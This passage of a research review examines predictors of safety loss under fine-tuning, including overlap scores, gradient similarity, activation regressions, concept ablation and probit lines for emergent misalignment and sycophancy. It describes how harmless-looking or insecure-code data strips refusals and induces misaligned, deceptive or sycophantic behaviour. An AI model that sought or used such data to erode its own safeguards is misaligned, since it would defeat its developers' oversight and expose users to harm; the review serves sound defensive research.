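| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the financial, medical and openly harmful datasets had clearly higher overlap scores than the ordinary ones. The Alpaca examples chosen by gradient had scores similar to those of the ordinary datasets, even though they raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection added noise, or that Alpaca is too varied for the score to work well.

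Grouping the datasets also makes the overlap score look more accurate than it was. Springer and colleagues class school mathematics as benign and report low overlap for benign data. But training on the mathematics data raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, much closer to its level after training on openly harmful examples than to that of the untouched model. The same data raised Llama's harmfulness only to 1.38. A developer needs to know about this difference, and could not learn of it from a score that is low for mathematics in both models.

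The size of the weight change could account for some of the separation. Doubling a weight change quadruples its score without altering its direction, so a dataset that moves the weights further will look more dangerous. Dividing the score by the squared length of $w$ would show whether direction also contributes to the separation.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new leading directions that the original Fisher matrix does not capture, and that its limited updates make curvature more important. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, so this failure matters in practice. In two cases, Llama's harmfulness did not rise after LoRA fine-tuning, ending at 1.10 compared with 1.11 before. This contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

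The most serious objection is that the score can't be computed before training has finished, because its formula uses $\Delta W$. Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk in advance, from only the fine-tuning data and a Fisher matrix computed beforehand. But by the time $\Delta W$ exists, the developer could test the model directly. Replacing $\Delta W$ with the first gradient step would make the score available in advance, but according to their own theory, that step can look safe when the full path is not.

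### Does safety have directions of its own?

An overlap with "safety directions" is a warning about safety only if those directions do something specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They took the weight change that alignment training had made, found its leading singular directions, and measured how much of a later update $\Delta$ lay in the top $k$ of them:

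$$\frac{\|P_k\Delta\|_F^2}{\|\Delta\|_F^2}.$$

Here $P_k$ projects onto those directions. The share was about the same for updates from harmful data, updates from mathematics data, and randomly chosen directions. But the leading directions had more effect on behaviour. Keeping only the part of an update that lay in them preserved more of both the mathematics gain and the harm than keeping an equally large random part.

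They then fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and tried to filter out the harm. For Qwen-2.5-3B, training raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. At the middle filter setting, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness was 1.69, so the model kept about a third of the accuracy gain and two-fifths of the increase in harmfulness.

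In the aligned models, the leading directions of the harmful update also overlapped more with those of the mathematics update than with alignment. Like spillover, this overlap can indicate how strongly an update will change a model, but not whether the change is for the better.

The result covers directions taken from weight changes, whereas Springer and colleagues took theirs from the Fisher matrix, so it doesn't refute their theory. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations and found that harmful and harmless prompts share many high-variance directions, but another direction could still separate the two kinds of prompt. Two clouds of points can have the same covariance and sit side by side, so that projecting them onto the line joining their centres separates them perfectly.

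Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *AsFT*, defined the safety direction in yet another way, as the direction in weight space from an unaligned model to its aligned version. They observed that movement at right angles to this direction quickly damages safety, whereas in Springer and colleagues' theory, movement at right angles to the sensitive directions is harmless. These can both be true, because the direction in which alignment moved the weights may not be one that refusal is most sensitive to. A developer therefore needs to know which "safety direction" an overlap score refers to before using it.

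Even the Fisher matrix does not quite fit the collapse theory. Guo and colleagues found that it was concentrated, with the largest eigenvalue making up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions. But alignment training made refusal less sensitive, reducing the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, refusal sensitivity fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

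Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a late pathway that routes harmful requests to a refusal. Part of the change in sensitivity could reflect how confident the model is in refusing. Their version of the Fisher matrix uses the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. For a single yes-or-no choice with refusal probability $p$, this gradient is proportional to $1-p$, and the eigenvalues to $(1-p)^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut the eigenvalues a hundredfold, and losing refusals would raise them again. But a change in confidence alone would scale the eigenvalues of every layer equally, so it can't explain why only the last layers became more sensitive.

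They also copied activations between the models before and after fine-tuning. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. This result is weak evidence of where the damage began, because the final activation almost completely determines the next token, wherever in the network the change occurred.

Their recovery experiments are more informative. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on only 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. For a Llama model whose earlier training included 256 extra safety examples, starting the response with a stock refusal reduced unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% without further training. The model had evidently kept much of what it needed to refuse. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related pattern, the "rehearsal priming effect", in which a model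 that has lost its alignment relearns it faster than it first learned it.

### Gradients of individual training examples

The one-step kernel equation suggests a measure that a developer can compute before training: how closely the gradient of a training example matches that of a harmful answer. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, scored each example $z$ by

$$\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{safe}}\rangle ,$$

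where $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are average gradients for harmful answers and for refusals of the same requests. Reddy and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples with the highest scores raised the rate of successful attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

Guo and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples that this method ranked safest. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after training.

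| Earlier safety training | 100 safest-looking examples | 100 random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.7 | 76.2 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 54.2 | 83.0 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 54.6 | 63.4 |

The ranking helped predict the outcome, but even the examples ranked safest removed most of the model's refusals. A second ranking method also helped in the first two cases. In the third, the examples it ranked safest did more damage than random ones (70.6% versus 63.4%).

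Choosing the best-ranked examples can fail to preserve safety when all the examples share a harmful effect. Suppose each example lowers the refusal score by 10 points, plus or minus up to 3 depending on its content. Even the best examples would lower the score by 7 points, which may still be enough to remove refusal. A shared push towards compliance is plausible in Alpaca because every answer complies with its request. A ranking only shows how examples differ, so it can't forecast whether safety will survive, which depends on their total effect.

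Reddy and colleagues compared gradients with much less computation by using only a model's last four transformer blocks and compressing the gradients. They tested whether this method could connect insecure code with the harmful answers that emerge after training. They compared 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with a model's own misaligned answers. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing insecure from secure code by similarity to those answers.

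| Model | Gradients after training on insecure code | Gradients before |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.865 | 0.431 |

The high figure of 0.865 comes from a model that was already misaligned. Before the training that misaligned it, the same comparison in Mistral gave a result slightly in the wrong direction. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the relationship appears only after the model has become misaligned. That conclusion is too strong for Qwen, whose figure before the training was 0.552, well above what chance would usually produce with so many code examples. But even the figures from before the training use harmful answers that a developer could not have collected until the model had become misaligned.

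The measure also depended heavily on the model. When the misaligned Qwen computed gradients for Mistral's harmful answers, the figure was 0.247, so secure code looked more similar to those answers than insecure code did. With the two models' roles swapped, the figure was 0.832.

Another experiment in the paper comes much closer to a forecast. Reddy and colleagues used the small model Qwen3-0.6B to compare the gradients of all 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 training set with those of a fixed collection of unsafe responses. They removed the most similar 20% of examples, trained three other models on the rest, and attacked them with optimized suffixes. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

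| Model | All data | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

Here the measure used no information from the models it was meant to protect, and it outperformed a judge that read the text. It identified data that, at least on average, made models easier to attack, but it did not predict the size of the effect. More filtering was not always better. For Llama, removing 40% of the data gave a rate of 39%, about the same as removing none, presumably because the filter had begun to discard examples that helped.

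Some of the examples it removed, such as a plain greeting and a refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography, are hard to see as dangerous. The refusal may have scored highly because its topic matched the unsafe responses, though its message was the opposite. The mathematics examples it removed also contained error messages from failed code more often than those it kept. Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown that such features cause the loss of safety.

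### What activations reveal before training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how harmless its answers would be afterward. For each question, they measured the activation's squared length along 150 random directions and used these numbers in a regression. On held-out questions, the regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variance in harmlessness. Guessing the average gave a typical error of about 24 to 27 points, and the regression reduced this by 3 to 8 points.

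The method does not use the spectrum, because the directions were random. It also needs the fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores on many questions before it can predict the scores on others. Developers can therefore use it to extend a test to more questions after training, but not to identify a risky dataset before anyone has trained on it.

The regression might also be learning which topics are generally risky. The pretrained model's harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the fine-tuned model's, which would explain roughly 9% of the variance. Zhang and colleagues' predictions did better, but a regression on each question's wording or topic would be a fairer baseline.

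Their other measure is closer to spectral theory, and a developer could compute it entirely in advance. They found the 128 directions along which the activations of the training prompts varied most, and measured what fraction of a test prompt's activation lay in them:

$$\text{prompt overlap}=\frac{\|\hat a\|}{\|a\|}.$$

Here $a$ is the test prompt's activation minus the training average, and $\hat a$ is the projection of $a$ onto those directions. If a test prompt has high overlap, fine-tuning should change its activation in much the same way as it changes the training prompts' activations.

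Overlap predicted how well the training prompts' shifts could reproduce the test prompt's shift, but how closely depended on the layer and the tokens used. For the last token of the prompt, overlap explained 84% of the variation in layer 32 and 26% in layer 64, the last layer. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens gave 25% and 18%, respectively. Random directions explained 9% or less in every case, so the leading directions did carry information.

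Here the study measured the direction in which activations moved, and a model's activations can shift in a shared direction without its answers becoming harmful. Zhang and colleagues point out that prompt overlap ignores the training responses, which determine where the shift leads. The study used only LoRA and, for this part, only two Qwen models.

### What a developer could know in advance

The measures differ in how much of the outcome they need before they can predict it.

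| Measure | What it needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap score (Springer and colleagues) | The finished weight change | Which datasets damage refusal |
| Gradient similarity to emergent harmful answers (Reddy and colleagues) | Answers from a misaligned model | Which training examples are insecure code |
| Activation regression (Zhang and colleagues) | The fine-tuned model's scores on other questions | Which questions draw harmful answers |
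| Gradient similarity to known unsafe responses (Reddy and colleagues; Guo and colleagues) | A model, the training data and a set of unsafe responses | Which training examples damage refusal |
| Prompt overlap (Zhang and colleagues) | The original model and both sets of prompts | How similarly activations shift |

Only the last two are available before training. Gradient similarity is the better candidate because it accounts for the training responses and using it has changed real outcomes, but nobody has shown that it can predict whether a whole dataset is safe. Springer and colleagues' seven datasets would make a good test. A researcher could compute the similarity of each dataset on the original models, publish a predicted order, and only then fine-tune new models. The mathematics dataset would be especially informative, since it did far more damage to Qwen than to Llama.

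*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* suggests another possible predictor. In its theory, the loss of alignment depends on whether the fine-tuning data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. A developer could sample both kinds of answer before training, although a model that refuses reliably would rarely produce non-aligned ones.

### Removing directions during training

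Correlations between overlap and harm leave open whether the shared directions cause the harm. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* tests this by intervening. Researchers use interpretability tools to find directions in the activations that stand for unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they remove each direction $u$ from the activation $h$:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;h-(u^\top h)\,u\qquad\text{with } \|u\|=1 .$$

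The model must then learn the task without using those concepts. In the test on emergent misalignment, this reduced misaligned answers tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was trained on.

The earlier toy model of refusal shows why this could work. With strengths of 1 for harm and 4 for familiar phrasing, a harmful request in a new phrasing had a refusal score of only 0.2, while a harmless request in the familiar phrasing had a score of 0.8. If training uses the same examples and targets but cannot use the phrasing feature, it has to fit them with the harm feature alone. The harmful request's score then rises to 1, and the harmless request's score falls to 0.

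This is good evidence that the directions available during training affect what generalizes. The method needs no examples of the situations where misalignment would appear, but a developer still has to decide which concepts to remove, and one who didn't suspect a problem would not know which to choose.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that a misalignment direction found in one fine-tuned model can be removed from others trained on different data, and that removing it makes them behave well again. A developer could therefore look for the direction in a deliberately misaligned copy of a model and block it in later training runs.

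*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that a single direction accounts for a wider range of failures, including cases where fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety. The paper suggests that the long early phases of training shape a model far more than the short alignment phase does, so further fine-tuning tends to pull the model back towards its earlier state, along what it calls a reversion direction.

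In its main experiment, the cosine between this direction and the change in the model's activations was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along the direction lowered harmfulness after fine-tuning from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little reduction in task performance. The paper does not claim that this is the only direction that matters for safety.

The intervention is more convincing than the cosines. Every cosine exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, but that is an easy standard to beat. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so any two changes to them are likely to have a larger cosine than that. Comparing the reversion direction with other high-variance directions would be a harder test.

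The reversion direction comes from the model's history, so it is the same for every new dataset and cannot by itself identify the dangerous ones. The first update might identify them, since the cosine was already substantial at that point and a single update takes very little compute. To use it as an early warning, researchers would need to show that datasets with a stronger first-step pull in this direction later cause more harm.

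## Do simpler predictors do as well?

A developer who has already fine-tuned several models can often predict how far a behaviour will spread in the next one without computing a kernel. The behaviour's rate on other topics has a nearly linear relationship with its rate on the training topic, and this relationship is roughly the same across models. This method is a strong alternative to a spectral forecast, but it requires a finished training run and earlier measurements on the same topics.

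### One line for five models

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers. The unsafe training answers were about medicine or extreme sports. One advised a novice skateboarder to start with stairs and skip protective gear. After training on one of these topics, the models answered questions about both, and about cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. In the sycophancy experiments, the models were trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on finance, security and sports. Another language model judged the answers.

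The researchers repeated the training with learning rates from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$. On one model they also varied the amount of data, the number of passes through it, the batch size and the weight decay. Each run gave a rate of bad answers on the training topic, $p_{\text{in}}$, and one on each other topic, $p_{\text{out}}$. They then fitted

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

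The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the *probit*, converts a rate into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The slope $b$ describes how much the behaviour elsewhere changes when the behaviour in training changes.

With all five models pooled, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation ($R^2\ge0.9$) in each of 14 topic pairs, ten on unsafe advice and four on sycophancy.

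Suppose 90% of a model's answers on the training topic are unsafe, which is 1.28 on the probit scale, and the intercept is −1, a value chosen for illustration. With a slope of 0.63, the predicted value on the other topic is $-1+0.63\times1.28=-0.19$, or about 42% unsafe answers. With a slope of 0.37, it is −0.53, or about 30%.

### Predicting a model that was left out

In a harder test, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth model's result from its rate on the training topic.

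| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median $R^2$ | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative $R^2$ | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median error (percentage points) | 10.1 | 9.9 |

A negative $R^2$ means that the line's predictions were worse than guessing the left-out model's own average. The lowest $R^2$ was −6.81, for OLMo-3-7B trained on sports and tested on cooking. Its rate on cooking questions hardly varied, so even moderate errors made $R^2$ very low. The median error was about the same for both behaviours, so the higher $R^2$ for sycophancy does not mean that its rates were easier to predict to within a few points. Some error is unavoidable because the tests are small. For example, on the 85 questions about social life, a rate near 50% has a standard deviation of about 5 points from chance alone.

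The wide range of learning rates also makes a high $R^2$ easier to get. The model learns almost nothing at the lowest rates and learns the behaviour thoroughly at higher ones, so any two measures that both rise with training will look strongly related. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data, gives an example in which a few outliers produce a high $R^2$ without a strong linear relationship. It recommends checking whether a predictor ranks models correctly.

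When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first or last few layers, sycophancy was about as common on new topics as on the training topic. If the same holds when training changes every layer, a developer could predict sycophancy about as well without the line, by assuming the two rates are equal. The line is more useful for unsafe advice, where the slopes are well below 1.

A developer also cannot know $p_{\text{in}}$ until training has finished, but could still use the line to make a forecast by guessing $p_{\text{in}}$ in advance. For example, a developer who plans to train until 90% of answers show a behaviour could read the expected spread off a line from earlier models. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test this use. They held out models but not topics, and a new topic has no line until someone has measured several models on it.

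### Layers change the slope, and regularization hardly does

LoRA and weight decay restrict how much training changes the model, but they reduced unwanted spread only by weakening what the model learned. In Qwen2.5-14B, slopes under LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256 differed from those under full fine-tuning by at most 0.13. Slopes under different amounts of weight decay also differed by at most 0.13, so these settings mostly moved models along the line.

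The weight-decay result is weaker evidence than it looks. At each step, the optimizer, AdamW, shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With the strongest decay of 0.1, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and the standard 128 steps, the total shrinkage is about 0.01%. Decay this weak could hardly have changed the slope, whether or not the theory is correct. Varying the LoRA rank is a more serious test.

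Choosing which layers to train had a larger effect. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The last three had the lower slope in all ten pairs of topics for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. The same pattern appeared when Qwen2.5-14B learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For that task, they scored the answers against reference answers, without a judge.

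A lower slope can mean more spread when few training-topic answers are unsafe. Lines with slopes of 0.63 and 0.37 and the same intercept of −1 cross where half of those answers are unsafe. If only 10% are unsafe, the steeper line predicts 4% elsewhere and the shallower one 7%. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared runs with nearly equal rates of unsafe answers on the training topic. Training the last layers lowered the rate elsewhere by a median of only 2 points over all 1,450 comparisons, but by 28 points where both runs had learned the behaviour well enough to give unsafe answers at least half the time.

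Sycophancy was an exception, with nearly the same line for the first and last layers. The researchers suggest sycophancy spreads so easily that new topics behave like the training topic.

### Where the line came from

The idea comes from image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on familiar and shifted images. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later attempt to reproduce CIFAR-10, the probit line had an $R^2$ of 0.997. Neural networks, nearest-neighbour methods and kernel machines all followed it. Changing the amount of data or the training time moved a model along the line without changing the line.

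They proposed a simple explanation, in which two classes form round clouds of points and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. If the centre of each cloud is $m$ standard deviations from the boundary, the accuracy is $\Phi(m)$, and its probit is $m$. If a shift moves the centres to 70% of their former distance from the boundary and leaves the spread unchanged, every classifier's probit falls to $0.7m$. A plot of probits after the shift against probits before it is therefore a line with slope 0.7. For example, an accuracy of 90% falls to 82%.

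The argument fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Extra noise in a direction that had little variance hurts only the classifiers that rely on that direction, so two models that were equally accurate before the shift can differ widely in accuracy after it. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line's $R^2$ was 0.44 when the noise was equal in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images. Whether a line exists can therefore depend on how the covariances of familiar and unfamiliar inputs compare, which is the kind of information spectral theory uses.

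Under other shifts, models' accuracies on familiar and new data did not fall on a single line, even without added noise. Among models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, and weight decay during fine-tuning also affected the line.

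Later work found cases where the relationship reverses. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that, among models differing only in random seed and training time, those that did better on familiar data sometimes did worse on shifted data. This can happen when the data contain both a reliable feature and a misleading one. In the toy model of refusal, relying on familiar phrasing would help on familiar prompts and hurt on new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a reversal with coloured digits by adding wrong labels to training data in which colour hinted at the answer. The usual relationship returned when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. Safety data with many labelling errors could cause the same reversal.

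A model's results on one unfamiliar test may also be a poor guide to its results on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tracked their accuracy on seven other datasets during training. They removed the part of each accuracy that performance on familiar data could predict and compared the remainders. These rose and fell together for some pairs of datasets and moved in opposite directions for others, and the pattern changed from model to model. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7%, about chance, on another. A developer who has calibrated a line for cooking therefore can't assume it will work for cybersecurity.

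### Is the line evidence against spectral theory?

The line uses no eigenvalues, and it works for models with different architectures and presumably different kernels. Spectral theory may still help explain it, because kernel theory can produce such a line. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) proved that for kernel regression on random features, with no ridge and more features than examples, error on shifted inputs is a linear function of error on familiar inputs as the number of features varies.

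Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the training inputs along their $i$-th principal direction, and $r_i$ the variance of the test inputs along that same direction. If the shift leaves the total variance unchanged, their slope in the notation of the learnability formula is

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\omega+\overline{(1-L_i)\,r_i}}{\omega+\overline{(1-L_i)\,\lambda_i}},$$

where the bars denote averages over directions and $\omega$ is a constant that depends on the features. The slope is high when the test inputs vary more along directions that the model has learned poorly. Suppose half the directions have a variance of 9 and a learnability of 0.9, the other half have a variance of 1 and a learnability of 0.5, and $\omega=0$. If the test inputs swap the two variances, the slope is $4.6/1.4=3.3$. Without the swap it would be 1, although the training and test spectra are the same in both cases.

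This theorem covers squared error, without a probit transform, for models that differ only in size. It shows that a line is compatible with a spectral explanation, but it doesn't explain the lines for unsafe advice.

The one-step kernel equation suggests an explanation for those, though what follows is interpretation and nobody has tested it. Assume that an answer is unsafe when a score $f$ plus bell-curve variation exceeds zero, so that the probit of the unsafe rate is proportional to $f$. Let $x$ stand for a typical prompt on the training topic and $x'$ for one on another topic. Each training step changes $f(x')$ by $K(x',x)/K(x,x)$ times as much as it changes $f(x)$. If that ratio stays stable and the variation is equally wide on both topics, the two probits follow a line with slope

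$$b=\frac{K(x',x)}{K(x,x)}.$$

The learning rate and the length of training cancel out of the slope, $K(x',x)/K(x,x)$. LoRA of sufficient rank should barely change the slope, because it nearly preserves the tangent kernel. But freezing layers can change the slope, because the tangent kernel is a sum with one term for each trained layer, and freezing a layer removes its term. Suppose the early layers contribute 4 to $K(x,x)$ and 2.8 to $K(x',x)$, while the late layers contribute 6 and 2.4. Training only the early layers gives a slope of $2.8/4=0.7$, training only the late ones gives $2.4/6=0.4$, and training both gives $5.2/10=0.52$.

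The slope for the whole model should therefore lie between the lowest and highest slopes for separate groups of layers. For OLMo-3-7B, trained on medicine and tested on sports, Mukherjee and colleagues measured 1.15 for the first layers, 0.69 for the last and 0.82 for the whole model. This result is consistent with the prediction, but many other explanations would also put the whole model in the middle. The kernel account also doesn't explain why different models should have similar ratios, and the experiments used a variant of Adam, which needs a different kernel from plain gradient descent.

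A proper test would compute the ratio for each group of layers on the original models, publish the predicted slopes, and only then fine-tune. OLMo would be the most informative case because its slope was only 0.16 when trained on sports and tested on medicine, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. If OLMo's kernel ratio before training were not unusually low, that would count against the explanation. If the ratio did predict OLMo's low slope, a developer could estimate slopes for topics that nobody has calibrated, using only example prompts and answers. Unlike overlap scores that need the finished weight change, the ratio can be computed before training.

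Mukherjee and colleagues also steered the model by adding an "unsafe" direction to its activations. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and the slopes showed no consistent trend with depth. These results aren't evidence for or against the kernel account, which is about changes to weights.

### Training time and model size

Training length and model size are even simpler predictors. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) repeated the original insecure-code experiment on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, using two random seeds. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with one seed.

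Larger models tended to be affected more. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67. But only a few models had more than 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation could be due to the two largest effects or to differences between model families.

They also found that misalignment often appeared after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the final coding skill and no significant misalignment. However, a difference that isn't significant is not necessarily small. One run of the DeepSeek base model counted as unaffected with a difference of 1.34 on a ten-point scale, while a Qwen run with a difference of 1.02 counted as misaligned because its result was less noisy.

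Early stopping may be compatible with the probit line, even though the line implies that a behaviour spreads less only if the model learns it less well. The probit of a rate keeps rising after the rate itself has almost levelled off. With a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −3, a model that shows the trained behaviour 93% of the time in training shows it 2% of the time elsewhere, and one that shows it 99.9% of the time in training shows it 15% of the time elsewhere. On a plain percentage scale, the behaviour would therefore seem to spread only after the model had learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein measured coding skill and misalignment in different ways, so we can't tell from their data whether this explains the early-stopping result.

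Early stopping worked much less well when the training data were closer to the test. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of the learning. No checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the trained skill. A developer would therefore need to know in advance how closely the training data relate to the behaviour at risk, and could not learn that from training time or model size.

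### Predictions depend on how researchers score answers

A forecast of misalignment depends on how misalignment is scored. Mukherjee and colleagues had a judge score about 547,000 answers from their models twice. The judge classed 25.4% as unsafe under their own instructions, but only 4.3% of the same answers as misaligned under those from the original emergent misalignment study. Nearly all the disagreements were answers classed as unsafe but not misaligned. The probit lines held across three scoring methods, with slopes between 0.56 and 0.70 for full fine-tuning. But because the rates changed, a developer can't fit a line with one scoring method and apply it to rates from another.

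Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built the EMERGE benchmark to reduce such problems. It tests eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and removes questions on the same subjects as the training data. For 12 of the 13 training datasets, they also trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. These copies showed almost no increase in misalignment, which makes it unlikely that the test prompts alone caused the effect. The benchmark also checks whether fine-tuning made the model less capable, since a confused model can give bad answers without being malicious.

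EMERGE reports each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If deception rises from 60% to 70% of answers, the score is $0.10/0.40=0.25$. Scores for eight models, averaged over behaviours and datasets, ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so this result doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's finding about models above 200 billion. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, which may have inflated its score.

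The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may have more to do with the training method than with safety. Domingues and colleagues point out that LoRA left unchanged many of the weights this model uses to combine information across tokens. If that is the cause, a forecast based on model size or family would not account for it, but a tangent kernel computed over the trained weights might.

Most predictors forecast a single overall rate, which also hides which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight questions from the original study. In 68% of these pairs, the scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of zero on those questions, yet their score for discrimination rose by 0.18, so a predictor could correctly forecast the zero rate and still miss this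 increase.
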